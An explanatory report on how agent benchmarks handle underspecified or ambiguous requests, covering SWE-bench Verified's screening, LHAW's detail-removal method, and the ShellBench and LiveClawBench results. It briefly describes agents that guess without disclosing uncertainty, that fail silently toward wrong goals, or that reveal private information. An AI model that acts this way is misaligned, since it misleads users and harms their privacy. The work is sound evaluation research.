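# Underspecified and ambiguous requests as a missing condition in agent benchmarks

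## What is an underspecified request, and why do benchmarks leave it out?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands, searching and sending messages. It chooses each step based on the results of the last. An underspecified request lacks information the agent needs to do what the user intends. People make such requests of colleagues all the time, and the colleagues know the missing detail, look it up or ask. An agent has the same options but usually less background knowledge. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks researchers use to compare agents, mostly leave out such requests because their designers write out each task's goal, inputs and limits.

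### The parts of an agent test

An agent's behavior depends on both the model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model its tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model can see, and runs the actions the model proposes. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic explains in the definitions section of its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

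A benchmark task consists of an instruction, an environment and a hidden check. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making vague versions of benchmark tasks, uses the example "Send the report to the team". To build a test around this request, a benchmark author would set up a simulated office with shared folders, a mail server, a chat system and a staff directory. After the agent finished working there, a script would inspect the mail server to see whether the March sales report had reached the five people on the sales team and nobody else. The agent never sees the script, and its own account of what it did doesn't affect the result. Similarly, in an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks only whether the reservation is in the database.

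The script depends on facts that the instruction leaves out. A fully specified version might be "Email the March sales report, the PDF in the finance folder, to the five people on the sales team, and leave out the page on individual pay." An agent that gets the short version has to find those facts, ask for them or make them up.

### What a request can lack

Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 tasks set in a simulated software company, and sorted the missing information that caused the failures into four kinds.

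| Kind | What it settles | A request that lacks it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the user wants, and what counts as finished | "Write the summary." | A summary for whom, and how long |
| Constraint | Rules, thresholds and limits on the work | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | The file, data source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
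| Context | Background needed to read the request correctly | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and whether by email or chat |

The kinds of gap can overlap. Pu and colleagues classify "Send the report to the team" as a context gap, but "the report" is also an input gap if the finance folder holds several reports, and the unmentioned pay page is a constraint gap. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only three kinds, combining inputs with context, and defines constraints more narrowly as which actions the agent may take, what it may access, and what needs approval. A missing flight budget is clearly a constraint gap under Pu and colleagues' definition but an awkward fit under Huang and colleagues', so results about "constraints" from the two benchmarks concern partly different things.

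The gap can be an ambiguity, where the wording allows several reasonable readings, or a missing detail, which the request doesn't mention at all. If the company has two sales teams, "Send the report to the sales team" is ambiguous, while "Send the report" lacks a recipient. Huang and colleagues wrote both forms for each task and count both as underspecification. One of their complete requests is for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version calls for a suitable summary, and the missing-detail version identifies the file but no deliverable. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information that makes a task unsolvable, and treat ambiguity separately. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, a benchmark of coding and database tasks, add contradiction, where two statements cannot both hold, as when one requirement grants administrators a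 special privilege and guidance from another source denies it.

Under the definition in *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a request is underspecified when it lacks information an expert would need to produce a successful solution. A bug report that doesn't name the faulty file is not underspecified by this definition, because an expert can find the file by searching the code. Missing information is harder to spot when the request still reads clearly. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users between 18 and 34, shortened to a request to find all users. An agent that does exactly what the short request asks will fail the original check. Nothing in the wording could have alerted the agent, so Pu and colleagues class such a variant as a new task and discard it.

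### Why benchmark authors write everything out

In most agent benchmarks, automatic checks compare the agent's work with one expected result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reviewed 17 widely used benchmarks and their grading methods, which include running tests on the agent's code, matching its answer against a stored string, and comparing the final state of a database or website with the expected state. Each method gives wrong grades when the instruction allows results that the check rejects. Their checklist therefore advises benchmark authors to state the required answer format in the task description. Anthropic's guide gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Some of its tasks asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests looked for the script at one particular path,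 so a competent agent could fail by saving a working script in another sensible place.

Good solutions to the same software task can vary widely. Henry Ehrenberg, who led the research behind Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), illustrates this with a real change to Harbor, a framework for running agent tests. The change let one test consist of several steps, and Harbor recognises such a test by a folder called "steps". The engineer could as well have called it "phases". Someone who writes a test before seeing the solution has to choose one name to look for, and must either put that name in the instruction or fail good solutions that use another. After a few dozen such decisions, the instruction is a technical specification. The project's website shows two instructions side by side. One, from an earlier benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, runs to 6,008 characters and names about 39 functions,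 files and other code symbols. The other is a 639-character chat message with no code symbols.

### How SWE-bench lost its vague tasks

The best-documented case of authors removing vagueness is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from issues (bug reports and feature requests) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that closed it. The agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass all the tests, some of which fail before the original fix and pass after it, while others check that existing behaviour still works.

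Issues make poor benchmark tasks because people wrote them for colleagues who knew the project and could reply. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test passes only if the function emits a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) judges the task nearly impossible as posed.

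OpenAI, which was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue text was too vague for a fair test and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the harshest of the three ratings, which flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. It removed 68.3% of the tasks in all and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

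The 38.3% is a generous count because one strict reviewer in three was enough to flag a task, and OpenAI itself called the filter probably overzealous. If the three had judged independently, each would have needed to flag only about 15% of the tasks to produce a combined 38%. People who read the same text agree more often than chance, so the rate for a single reviewer probably lay between 15% and 38%. With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones. Part of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also went up among tasks of similar difficulty.

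SWE-bench Verified was a standard benchmark for coding agents until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because some tests were still flawed and models showed signs of having trained on the solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task based on a programmer's fix for three bugs in one function of a mathematics library. The task description covered only one of the bugs, and models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two. In February, OpenAI attributed such failures to tests that were too wide. By July, when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The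 new name is reasonable because the fault is a mismatch between the description and the tests. The same description would be a good instruction if the tests covered only the bug it describes.

### A defect to remove or a condition to test

OpenAI's screening treats vagueness as a defect in the test, and the best reason for that view is fairness to the agent. When a check enforces something that nobody could have known, failing it is not evidence of low skill. Anthropic's guide says that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and that ambiguity in the task adds noise to scores. It also suggests treating a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a strong model as a sign of a broken task. Impossible tasks also bias scores downward, and for a developer that watches a benchmark for early signs of dangerous autonomy, underestimating an agent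 is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI test agents on vague requests because they consider handling missing information part of an agent's ability, and a benchmark with only complete instructions cannot measure it. Two agents may score the same on complete instructions, but if a request doesn't specify which team should get the pay page, one would check and the other would mail it to the whole company.

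The two views conflict less than they seem to, because testing for vagueness requires a clean benchmark to start from. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took their definition of underspecification from the rubric of the SWE-bench Verified reviewers. They had a language model turn each of the 500 issues those reviewers had approved into a short summary with details removed. The naturally vague issues that the reviewers rejected have no verified complete versions, so nobody could tell whether an agent failed on them because it lacked information or skill.

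Snorkel AI takes a third approach, which is to keep the request loose and make the grading flexible. In its benchmark, a second agent reads the submitted code and writes tests to suit it, following recipes from human experts, so a folder called "phases" passes as easily as one called "steps". The tests may cover the behaviour in the request, conventions of the existing code that affect how it works, and good practices that have no defensible alternative. This makes grading slower, more expensive and less repeatable. It also suits only requests where the user would accept any sensible choice. It would not help in the example of the report and the team, because the user there has particular recipients in mind.

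### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Suppose a user wants a report as a file but hasn't mentioned the format. Four formats are equally plausible, the benchmark's check accepts only one, and nobody is available to answer questions. An agent that picks a format passes 25% of the time on average, while one that stops to ask delivers no file and always fails.

If a benchmark of 100 tasks includes 20 such tasks, and two agents both solve the 80 precise ones, the agent that guesses can expect to score 85 and the agent that asks gets 80. The guessing agent scores higher even though it delivers, on average, 15 wrong files without mentioning its uncertainty. Repeated attempts widen the gap. Many benchmarks report pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. If the agent guesses independently each time, its chance of picking the right format at least once is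 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" and requests for clarification. Abstaining always earns zero, while some answer always has a chance of being correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including SWE-bench, score this way. The proof is nearly trivial, and it does not show that guessing is bad. If 95% of users wanted a PDF, a sensible colleague would send a PDF too. The problem is that the scoring rule still favours guessing when the chance of being right is one in a hundred.

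A pass also doesn't show where the agent got the missing detail. The agent may have guessed it by luck, inferred it correctly from something in the environment, or remembered it. When OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, it found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests depended on a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's public release notes.

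Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. The instruction would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while "I don't know" would still earn zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right has a positive expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of one half, the penalty is one point, and the guess among four formats has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which is lower than the zero for "I don't know". They want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, since one more specialised test would do little against the many that reward guessing.

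The penalty makes silence better than a bad guess for an agent, but the report still does not go out. Asking helps only if someone can answer, so the newer benchmarks give the agent an ask tool for questioning the user and a simulated user, a program that holds the missing details. A lucky guess would still score the same as a good question. Elfeki and colleagues therefore accept only gaps that an agent could not plausibly fill by searching or guessing, and drop any task that their reference models pass more than 5% of the time without the ask tool. The choice among four formats would not qualify, because an agent could guess it. Passing the remaining tasks is good evidence that the agent asked, but these tasks cannot show whether an agent knows when a guess would have been good enough.

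## How much do real requests leave unsaid?

Benchmarks with missing details are worth building only if people leave details out when they give agents real work. Logs of programmers using coding agents are the best place to check, because some programmers upload theirs to public GitHub projects, where researchers can read them. Three studies from 2026 examine such logs, all of which come from SpecStory or Entire.io. SpecStory saves a programmer's chats with an assistant as text files inside the project, and Entire.io records agent sessions together with the code changes they led to.

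### Requirements that arrive after the first attempt

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,579 SpecStory sessions in which 899 developers worked with Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into code editors. A language model sorted the 74,998 messages by purpose. Only 5.9% asked for something that did not exist yet, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or half-finished code. Another category, 7.2% of messages, redirected an assistant whose code ran but wasn't what the developer had meant. Some messages fell into both of the last two groups. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, a sixth of the length of the SWE-Bench Pro instruction on Snorkel AI's website, and later messages averaged 499.

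A later correction doesn't prove that the first request was incomplete. Some developers were complaining that the assistant had ignored earlier instructions. In other cases, the developer's plans or the software had changed. One developer, for example, added a field on the server side and asked the assistant to update the interface to match. No question at the start could have uncovered that requirement, because the developer didn't have it yet. Benchmarks that delete a detail from a finished description leave out this situation, because their simulated user has every answer from the start.

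*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of logs, shows even more correcting. It contains almost 18,000 Entire.io sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Pushback includes reports of ordinary bugs, so the 50.2% does not measure how often requests were vague.

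Baumann and colleagues also had a language model label the user in each session. A "vague requester" gives a loose instruction and leaves the decisions to the agent, while an "expert nitpicker" keeps one goal throughout and corrects how the agent pursues it. Nitpickers were the most common type, and they made up 36.7% of sessions even when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Many of these users apparently had firm preferences that they hadn't written down at the start.

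Both samples lean towards enthusiasts. Two thirds of the projects in *Programming by Chat* have a single contributor, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own code repository, so they show how people work on the logging tool itself. Neither sample includes private company code. SWE-chat also omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, because those logs never reach the public repository. Some of those sessions may have gone wrong because the request was vague.

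### How often a gap causes visible trouble

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tried to separate the causes of these corrections. It pooled a fresh download of the SpecStory logs with the first release of SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Its results therefore give a closer look at much the same programmers, not an independent confirmation. A language model searched each session for points where the developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. A second pass removed every claim the log didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

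An ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instruction was a cause in 15.4% of the episodes, or about 21% of those with a known cause. Failure to follow a clear instruction was a cause in 36.5% of all episodes, and in 26.9% the cause couldn't be determined from the log. Faulty instructions contributed most often when the agent had acted on a misreading of the request, where they were a cause in 44.1% of episodes. In one example, a developer wanted a list split into pages to click through, and the agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling.

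By these figures, gaps in instructions led to about 2,500 objections, or one for every eight sessions. The number is rough, because two human annotators picked the same causes for only 65% of a test sample, and the language model matched the answer they settled on 72% of the time. The count also includes only gaps that developers complained about in the chat, so it misses those the agent filled as the developer would have and those the developer fixed in the code without comment. None of the three teams counted how many requests lacked a needed detail, which would be hard to do from logs because the reader would have to know what the developer had in mind.

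Contradictory instructions were rare. Tang and colleagues began with a separate category for them, but merged it into underspecified instructions after finding that it covered 0.11% of cases. Elfeki and colleagues deliberately include contradictions in HIL-BENCH. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent notices them, but scores on those tasks measure how agents handle a rare situation, at least among programmers who log their chats.

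### A short request can be complete

In *Programming by Chat*, 33.8% of the messages were 50 characters or shorter. One reads "Nope, still gray," which is useless out of context but clear to an assistant that has just tried to change the colour of something. Tang and colleagues treat such messages as underspecified communication. They conclude that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks assume a complete, self-contained task description, and that everyday use systematically violates this assumption.

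Everyday requests are not self-contained, but that doesn't mean they are incomplete. An assistant in a code editor can see the conversation, search the whole project and run the program. Under the definition in Ambig-SWE, a request is incomplete only if an expert would need more information to succeed, and an expert with the same access could act on many of these short messages. "Send the report to the team" is complete in a company that has one report, one team and a habit of emailing the report every Monday.

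A long message can still be underspecified. Messages with a pasted error log had a median length of 718 characters, but such a log may not show what the program should do instead. Benchmark tasks made from logged chats have to include the earlier conversation. An agent given only "Nope, still gray." would lack information that the user had already provided.

### Naturally vague issues and machine-shortened ones

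GitHub issues allow a more direct comparison, because reviewers had already marked some SWE-bench issues as underspecified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared those with the short versions that GPT-4o had written for Ambig-SWE, using a method that looks for traits more common in one set of texts than in the other. The naturally underspecified issues contained more code snippets, error messages, links, references to files and lines, and information on how to reproduce the problem. They also had more half-finished sentences and thinking aloud. The comparison found no trait that was more common in the GPT-4o versions.

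The missing error messages probably matter most. An agent can search the code for the exact text of an error, and it can use steps to reproduce a fault to check whether its fix worked. The links matter less, because the agents in the experiment could not open outside pages. A real vague issue may leave out what the reporter wants but still point to the right part of the code, while a shortened issue can lack both. A drop in score on the shortened issues therefore probably overstates how much worse an agent would do on a typical vague bug report.

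Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that some natural issues are just as vague as their synthetic ones, and the chat logs suggest that developers talking to an assistant often leave out the error message too. In *Programming by Chat*, 14.8% of messages described a fault in the developer's own words and 8.8% pasted machine output. So the synthetic issues exaggerate the vagueness of typical GitHub issues but are closer to what developers type into a chat window, where they can add missing details in a later message.

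### Benchmarks that imitate everyday requests

Coding logs reveal little about people who ask an assistant to sort receipts or plan a dinner. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) draws on the largest known collection of such requests, 10,456,576 anonymised queries to personal AI assistants from users who agreed to share them for research. The queries and even their summary statistics are unpublished because of privacy concerns. The lead author is the chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, whose own harness is one of the five compared. Koc (2026) argues in the announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, that most benchmarks pose clearly defined problems while real requests are "rarely so organized". That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against the queries.

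The team grouped similar queries and had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read 100 queries from each of the 250 largest groups. The model kept the 233 coherent groups and wrote a short scenario for each. Developers then invented a user's files and a task to fit a scenario, and two senior reviewers had to accept each task. This produced 100 tasks. For the 90 that a language model grades, the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace has 188 files. The developers wrote these requests from scenarios, so the 43-word median doesn't measure how people write. The reviewers also checked that tasks were fair, which tends to remove requests that nobody could interpret.

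In one task, the user wants a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. The workspace has a saved listing that shows one place as open, an email confirming that it is closed that evening for a private event, and a booking at the more distant of two branches with the same name. The user also asks the agent to name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, so the short request and the files together were enough to identify it. Only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only on naming the files, which the user had explicitly asked for.

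The harness made a large difference here. Given the same request each time, GPT-6.1 Sol failed on file names alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

Across 53,100 runs with 12 models, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. The remaining 37.5% should not be attributed to vague requests alone. A task passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median task has between seven and eight. GPT-6 Astra also broke a safety criterion in 9.4% of its runs, for example by revealing private information. Grading errors affect the results too. In a sample of individual verdicts, human graders upheld 186 of the automatic judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

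GPT-6 Astra also solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. A few of those passes may be lucky guesses, but each task has so many criteria that most show the agent could find what it needed without asking anyone. ShellBench is a good test of whether an agent can work from a short request in a messy folder. Koc and colleagues did not run a fully specified version of each task, so the scores can't show how much a fuller request would have helped.

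*LiveClawBench* gets closer to the question because it labels its tasks by what makes them hard. Long, Du and colleagues (2026) built its 134 assistant tasks on simulated services such as email and calendars. They drew candidate requests from open-source OpenClaw usage patterns and extended tasks from older benchmarks, so this is not a sample of real requests either. One of the six difficulty labels, "implicit goal resolution", marks tasks where the agent has to infer a constraint or intention that the user did not state. Across 17 models, the average score was 17.4 points lower (out of 100) on tasks with this label than on tasks without it.

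How the agents failed on these tasks is more informative than the size of the drop. The stronger models visibly worked harder and took more steps when a task involved several services, but their behaviour hardly changed when the goal was unstated. They carried out a series of sensible-looking actions towards the wrong result, so a user watching would have had little warning. Long and colleagues call this a silent failure mode.

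The 17.4-point drop comes from comparing different tasks. A task with an unstated goal may also involve more services or corrupted starting data, and either would lower the score. Tasks with other difficulty labels showed similar drops, 17.0 points when the environment changed during the work and 20.6 when the agent had to recheck its result after such a change. For the five strongest models, the difficulty labels together accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks and the subject area for another 9.6%, which leaves over 70% unexplained.

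An agent can also score low after guessing correctly. Long and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, sometimes worked out the intended action but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form. These runs scored low, although some users would have preferred that caution. Isolating the effect of vagueness requires running the same task with the same files and checks, once with the detail in the request and once without it.

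## How far do scores fall when details are removed from a task?

Pu and colleagues designed LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) to measure how much scores fall when instructions leave out details. They took tasks from three existing agent benchmarks, removed details from the instructions, and kept the original files and checks. They then tested five models with both the complete and the shortened instructions. Scores fell by 14 to 58 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. The size of the drops also depends partly on how the team chose tasks and variants.

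### Starting from tasks that agents can do

If an agent fails a task even with complete instructions, removing a detail can't show how much that detail matters. Pu and colleagues therefore looked for tasks that strong models had already completed.

One source of tasks was MCP-Atlas, which tests whether an agent can pick and use the right tools from many outside services. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to such services.) An attempt passes if it produces at least 75% of the intermediate results that the grader checks for. The team kept the 222 tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each passed at least once in three attempts.

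The team started from 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark. It dropped those with fewer than three tests that a correct fix must turn from failing to passing, which left 417. It then kept the 100 that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved. This last filter probably also removed many of the tasks that OpenAI later judged broken, because three models are unlikely to all pass the same unfair test.

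The third source, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company, and the team used only tasks built around its file-sharing system. Models rarely completed these tasks in full, so the team kept the 13 of 33 on which three reference models had met at least half of the checkpoints on average. Four of those 13 had never been fully solved by any of the three models.

### Choosing which details to cut

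A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each instruction and marks its segments, which are short pieces of information such as a file name or a threshold. It can also see the grader's checkpoints and the record of a successful attempt, which help it identify the details that the work depended on. It then gives every segment two scores, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability is how likely the agent is to recover the right value without being told. The team ranks segments by a priority score:

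priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one payroll task, the agent has to combine a file of April attendance data with a PDF of salary rates and save each employee's total earnings in a new spreadsheet called "april-payroll.xlsx". Using the wrong attendance file would ruin the payroll, so that file's name has a criticality of 1. Without the name, an agent could still list the folder and find a likely file, so the guessability is 0.5. The priority score is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Nothing in the folder would reveal what to call the new spreadsheet, and a payroll saved under another name would fail the check. Under the same rules, the new spreadsheet's name would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, making it a better candidate for removal.

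The priority score is coarse, since its formula can only produce 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and its inputs are one model's estimates of what other models could guess. These weaknesses have limited effect because the score only helps decide which details to remove. Actual attempts at the task then show how much the removal lowers performance.

### Deleting, blurring and generalising

Gemini 3 Flash also writes the variants, by deleting, blurring or generalising a segment. In one original task, the agent must change a spreadsheet's header cells to sky blue, with the exact colour code given. Deleting that detail leaves an instruction to change the background colour. Blurring replaces it with "a specific shade of blue", and generalising replaces it with "an appropriate color".

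Removing details sometimes produces unrealistic or misleading requests. The same task asks for horizontally centred cell values, and deleting the detail turned this into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A user is unlikely to write that, and an agent might take it for a typing error. The code Pu and colleagues released gives a worse example of generalising, in which "Save to report.xlsx" becomes "Save to output.xlsx". The new request gives the wrong file name instead of omitting it, and a careful agent would have no reason to doubt it.

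The team compared the three methods on TheAgentCompany, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. It solved 29.6% of the variants with deleted segments, 27.5% of the generalised ones and 19.2% of the blurred ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to a confident wrong guess, while a plain gap may lead them to notice the problem and ask. The agent had nobody to ask in these runs, so only the guessing can explain these scores. All 285 variants in the finished benchmark have one or two segments deleted. They avoid the false file names, but they may understate the harm done by blurred wording like "Send the report to the team".

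### Sorting the variants by how attempts end

An agent attempts each variant three times without an ask tool, and the team compares the end states, which record which checkpoints each attempt met. On a task with three checkpoints, an attempt that meets only the first two ends in the state (1, 1, 0).

| Class | Rule | Example of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No attempt succeeds | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) |
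| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeds, and the end states differ | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds and ends in the same state | (1, 1, 1) three times |
| New task | No attempt succeeds, all end in the same state, and a language model judges that they did what the shortened text asks | (1, 1, 0) three times |

These rules are also the reason for the minimum of three tests per task on SWE-Bench Pro. If a task had only one such test, all failed attempts would look alike.

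The new-task class covers requests like a search for users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age limits. Success rates alone would make the shortened request look outcome-critical, because every attempt would fail the original check. A benchmark with many such variants would show a large drop in scores that no agent could avoid by being more careful. If agents had an ask tool, the benchmark would also reward them for questioning requests that have nothing wrong with them.

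To catch these cases, Gemini 3 Flash is given the shortened request and the three final answers, but not the original request. If it judges that all three answers agree and fulfil the shortened request, the team discards the variant. This removed 18 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany. The variant with the deleted header colour would probably survive, because three attempts could easily pick three different colours. The request for all users has one natural reading, but the request for a new background colour depends on a choice the user has already made and the agent doesn't know.

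The check can miss a variant that has become a new task, because it applies only when all three attempts end in the same state. Suppose all three attempts return the full list of users, but one also fails an unrelated checkpoint. The end states differ, so the variant stays in the benchmark as outcome-critical.

Three attempts per variant are too few to provide the "explicit guarantees" about the effect of missing information that Pu and colleagues claim on Scale AI's website. An agent that can solve a variant 30% of the time has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of failing three times in a row, which would label the variant outcome-critical. The published scores show that the sorting is imprecise. The team sorted the variants from TheAgentCompany using Gemini 3 Flash's attempts, so the model had solved every divergent variant at least once. In the later runs that produced the scores, again with three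 attempts each, it solved only 36% of the 30 divergent variants the team kept.

### The scores without an ask tool

Each cell below gives pass@3 in percent, first with the complete instructions and then with the shortened ones. The agents had no ask tool in either case.

| Model | MCP-Atlas (100 variants) | TheAgentCompany (85 variants) | SWE-Bench Pro (100 variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 → 47 | 62 → 32 | – |
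| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 → 46 | 54 → 32 | 93 → 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 42 | 62 → 34 | 88 → 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 → 39 | 54 → 29 | 96 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 44 | 69 → 32 | 87 → 73 |

Every model scored lower on every benchmark when details were removed. The differences between models are less meaningful, because with 100 variants a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between 47% and 42% on MCP-Atlas could easily be chance. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 an ask tool raised its MCP-Atlas score back up to 78%, which is good evidence that the missing details caused much of its loss.

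Three models scored 100% on MCP-Atlas because the team had kept only tasks that each of them had passed at least once, and some of those passes were probably lucky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in the selection, scored 87% and 93%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models used in the selection scored 88%, 96% and 93%, presumably because the team ran them again. A second run on MCP-Atlas would probably have lowered the three perfect scores to somewhere in the nineties, making the drops a few points smaller.

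On the other hand, pass@3 understates the harm, because only one of three attempts has to succeed. Pu and colleagues also report the average share of checkpoints met across all attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 88% to 63%, a drop of 24 points compared with 17 for pass@3. The larger drop is closer to what someone who sends a request once would experience, since they get only one attempt.

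The smaller losses on SWE-Bench Pro have three possible causes. An agent can often work out a missing detail from the surrounding code. It may also remember the original fix, since the tasks come from real GitHub issues. The team also chose gentler variants for this benchmark.

### Before and after on different sets of tasks

The score with complete instructions counts each task once, while the score with shortened instructions counts a task once for each of its variants. Tasks with many variants therefore weigh more in the second score. This affects SWE-Bench Pro, whose 100 variants come from 75 tasks, and TheAgentCompany, whose 85 variants come from only 13. On MCP-Atlas, each of the 100 variants comes from a different task, so both scores weigh every task equally.

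The published results include scores on the complete tasks for each class of variant, so this baseline can be corrected. Weighting each complete task by its number of variants increases Claude Opus 4.5's baseline on TheAgentCompany from 62% to about 68%, and its drop from 30 points to 36. The same correction changes almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's baseline is still 96%.

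Reweighting cannot fix a further problem with TheAgentCompany, which is that an outcome-critical label is partly a sign that the task was hard to begin with. The reference models had never fully solved four of the 13 tasks, so variants of those tasks are likely to fail three times and be labeled outcome-critical whether or not the missing detail matters. With no details removed, Claude Opus 4.5 solved the tasks behind the outcome-critical variants 54% of the time and those behind the benign variants 100% of the time. The share of checkpoints met is a better guide here, and it fell from 88% to 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

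### Removing two details instead of one

The MCP-Atlas variants include 38 with one missing segment and 62 with two. Scores were lower with two missing, but the second removal reduced them much less than the first.

| Model | Complete | One segment removed | Two segments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 40.3 |
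| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 38.7 |

Averaged over the five models, the score fell from 96% to about 50% with one segment missing and to about 39% with two. If each missing segment independently halved the chance of success, agents would solve about a quarter of the variants with two missing. The actual figure is higher, so the second missing segment often comes from a task the agent would already fail without the first, or contains something the agent can infer.

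The comparison is rough because the variants with one segment missing and those with two come from different tasks. The groups are also small, and the gap between GPT-5.2's 44.7% and 40.3% could easily be due to chance. All five models did worse with two segments missing, but they attempted the same variants, so an unusually hard set of two-segment variants would have lowered all their scores. Pu and colleagues call the result evidence of a predictable difficulty curve, but two points are weak evidence for a curve. A cleaner test would remove details one at a time from the same task.

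### How the choice of variants sets the average

The averages also depend on how many variants of each class the benchmark contains, and the team's target mix differs between sources. The table shows the number of variants in each class for two of the sources, with the pass@3 of some models on them.

| Class | MCP-Atlas variants | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro variants | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
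|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 31 | 45% | 0% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 34 | 88% | 100% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% | 35 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 100 | 47% | 100 | 79% | 69% |

The 47% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a weighted average (0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 73 + 0.2 × 90). The same results would average 61% with the mix the team used for SWE-Bench Pro, and 77% if a tenth of the variants were outcome-critical and six tenths were benign.

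In an extreme case, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants on SWE-Bench Pro and all of the others. The definitions guarantee this result if GPT-5.2's own attempts were used to sort the variants, because a variant is outcome-critical when all three attempts fail, and every other variant kept in the benchmark has at least one success. Its 69% score would then reflect only the team's decision to include 34 divergent and 35 benign variants.

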